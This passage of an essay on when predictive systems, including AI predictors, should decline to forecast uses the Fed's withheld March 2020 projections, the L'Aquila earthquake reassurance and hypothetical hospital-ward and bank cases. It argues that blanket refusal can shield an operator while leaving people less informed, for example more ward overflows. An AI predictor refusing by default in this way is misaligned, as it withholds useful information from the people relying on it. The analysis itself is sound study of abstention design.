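A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by looking less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who forecast only the near future, so that new public health measures would have little effect on the numbers they predicted. A forecast for the ward on Saturday morning could be accurate for the same reason, but it would come too late for anyone to postpone Friday's operations.

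### The Federal Reserve's missing projections

Every quarter, officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publish their individual forecasts for economic growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. On 13 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, *Fed's economic forecasts to give window into extent of coronavirus fears* (Dunsmuir, 2020) reported that the next set was due the following week. Officials instead met early, on Sunday 15 March. They cut interest rates by a percentage point to almost zero and announced at least $700 billion of bond purchases, but published no forecasts. The June *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (Federal Reserve, 2020) confirm that officials submitted none in March.

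Fed chair Jerome Powell said the outlook was changing daily and depended on the spread of the virus, which was "not something that's knowable". In remarks quoted in *nobody knows how hard coronavirus will* (2020), he added that a written forecast might have made communication less clear. He expected to publish the next forecasts in June.

The officials did lack evidence. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes for 15 March, few economic data yet covered the period since worries about the outbreak had grown, and new claims for unemployment benefits were still close to historic lows. But the officials did have a confidential staff paper on the outlook and its risks, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020), dated 6 March. According to FXStreet's *FOMC minutes*, they all expected economic activity to decline in the coming quarter, and many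 had repeatedly lowered their expectations. They knew the direction of the change but not its size, so outsiders could reasonably have read the missing forecasts as a sign of ignorance, bad news or both.

Officials worried that people would draw this kind of inference, though from the rate cut rather than the missing forecasts. In the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020* (2020), San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly acknowledged that people might think "we know something they don't know", but concluded that the Fed's duty to support the economy outweighed this risk. Governor Michelle Bowman shared the worry and would have preferred a much smaller cut, though she voted for the decision. Researchers can't easily tell how investors interpreted the missing forecasts, because investors learned about the rate cut and the bond purchases on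 the same evening.

The refusal was easier to defend because everyone could see its cause. Other forecasters were also holding back, and Hilton and American Airlines, for example, withdrew their earnings estimates even for the quarter that was about to end. Powell also said when the forecasts would return. The Philadelphia Fed cancelled a report that month and promised to resume "once the economic situation and outlook become clearer" (*Announcement Regarding the Monetary Policy Report*, 2020). Powell's date was probably the better promise, because people learn little from the timing when a forecaster resumes on a date set in advance. If it waits until things are clearer, people can infer its view of the outlook from the fact that it has resumed.

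The June forecasts suggest that forecasters don't have to stay silent when they are very uncertain. In the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2020), officials' forecasts for growth in 2020 ranged from −10.0% to −4.2%, with a median of −6.5%. All of them judged their uncertainty to be higher than the average of the previous 20 years. Such a range shows how much best guesses differ, so it can be too narrow if everyone makes the same mistake. But it would still have given people more information in March than no forecast did.

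Other formats could have helped too. *Incorporating Scenario Analysis into the Federal Reserve’s Policy Strategy and Communications* proposed publishing alternative scenarios, including one with an effective vaccine and one with persistently high unemployment. In October 2020, a Fed subcommittee recommended showing more of the uncertainty around the forecasts (Federal Reserve, *Recommended Changes to the Summary of Economic Projections*, 2020). Powell's argument is a convincing reason not to publish a single number that might have been out of date within days, but a less convincing reason to publish nothing for three months.

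### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A local technician who measured radon gas claimed he could predict earthquakes, and rumors of a large one spread. On 31 March, a government commission of experts met in the city. Its seismologists thought a large earthquake was unlikely but didn't rule one out.

The public heard a more comforting message. In a television interview before the meeting, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives later testified that the reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors, although local people traditionally spent the night outside after strong tremors.

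In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists and upheld the official's conviction, but shortened the sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015.

A forecast can't affect an earthquake, so announcing the correct probability would not have made it wrong. What people heard could still affect how many of them died. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake in the coming week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. "Very unlikely, but 100 times more likely than usual" would have been true, and would have let people decide whether to sleep outside. Silence would have given them less information but would not have discouraged their custom of sleeping outside. The reassurance was worse than either because it gave them a reason to abandon this easy precaution.

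Never discussing earthquakes, a policy that operators of AI predictors might think safest after the trial, would be safer for the operators than for the residents. The residents would still have heard the rumors and had to decide where to sleep.

### Who pays for silence

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) that predictions which steer events give new responsibilities to the people who develop, deploy and regulate predictive systems. These responsibilities remain when a system declines to forecast, because its operator has then chosen the consequences of silence.

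Declining is well justified when the predictor has no true statement that would leave people better off than silence, and the refusal doesn't reveal what the operator is trying to withhold. The usual reasons for declining are weaker on their own than they look. Even if no number would be true, a conditional statement may be. Even if silence would provoke less harm than any number, a different kind of answer might provoke less still. If the operator announced the refusal rule beforehand, people may learn nothing from a refusal, but the lack of information can still hurt them.

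A duty to warn is strongest when a danger is serious, people can reduce it cheaply and they don't already know about it. The ward meets all three conditions. If managers treat silence as no news, they can expect eight overflows in ten bad weekends, instead of two if they call in nurses each time. An operator who had the predictor decline because no single number was accurate would protect the predictor's record but expose patients to about six more overflows.

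When a predictor declines, people may also turn to another forecaster. Suppose the managers respond to a refusal by checking a website that always gives the ward's long-run average risk of 24%. They do nothing, and the actual risk is 80%. The managers have acted on a false number even though the predictor didn't announce one. Something similar happened when companies stopped giving earnings guidance and investors paid more attention to analysts, whose forecasts had become less accurate. Before declining, an operator should find out where else people will go for an answer.

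In the bank's case, the duty to warn may be a duty to warn a regulator rather than the public. Depositors who hear a warning can protect themselves only by withdrawing their money, which makes a failure more likely. A regulator could arrange emergency lending instead. The operator could have the predictor decline public questions but send its forecast to the regulator. The operator would have to announce this arrangement in advance and apply it to every bank, sound or not. Otherwise, people who noticed a call to the regulator could conclude that the bank was in trouble, which is what the public refusal was meant to prevent.

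### Should a refusal come with a reason?

A predictor can often decline part of a question and answer the rest. *HERA* (2026), a study of when AI agents should abstain, includes two versions of a task about whether to postpone an event because of the weather. One version provides all the forecast information the agent needs, while the other omits only Saturday's daytime chance of rain, so the agent can't tell whether that chance exceeds the limit for postponing. The right response is to report the rest of the forecast and decline only to decide whether to postpone. The ward's predictor could likewise report how many beds are free and how many flu cases are expected, even if it declined to estimate the risk of overflow.

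Even when no available answer to a question is correct, information about it can help answer a broader one. O'Neill and Costello's method abstains on groups for which every available label would be wrong, but still uses information about them to set limits for the larger groups they belong to. Suppose the problem ward's region has ten other wards, each with a 10% risk of overflow. The predictor could give an expected total of between 1.2 and 1.8 overflowing wards out of 11, because the problem ward adds between 0.2 and 0.8. This helps a regional planner position ambulances. For banks, the same technique could expose the bank that the predictor had declined to forecast.

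The earlier comparison of refusal messages showed that giving a specific reason helps the ward but endangers the bank. The effect also depends on the wording. If the predictor says "No single number would stay accurate, because the risk depends on whether you call in nurses," the managers learn that there is a risk and that calling in nurses could reduce it. If it says "Answering could start a run," it gives depositors a reason to withdraw their money.

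Any reason the predictor gives has to be true, even if a false one would keep depositors calmer. The safest reasons are ones that outsiders can check and that apply to many questions at once, as the pandemic did for the Fed.

If the system withholds numbers only because of the harm test, "noprediction" can itself give people a reason to suspect that the system predicted harm. But Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when the system's estimates are too uncertain. If three in four refusals on a topic were due to uncertainty, only one in four would be due to predicted harm, which would help protect a bank when the system declines to make a forecast about it.
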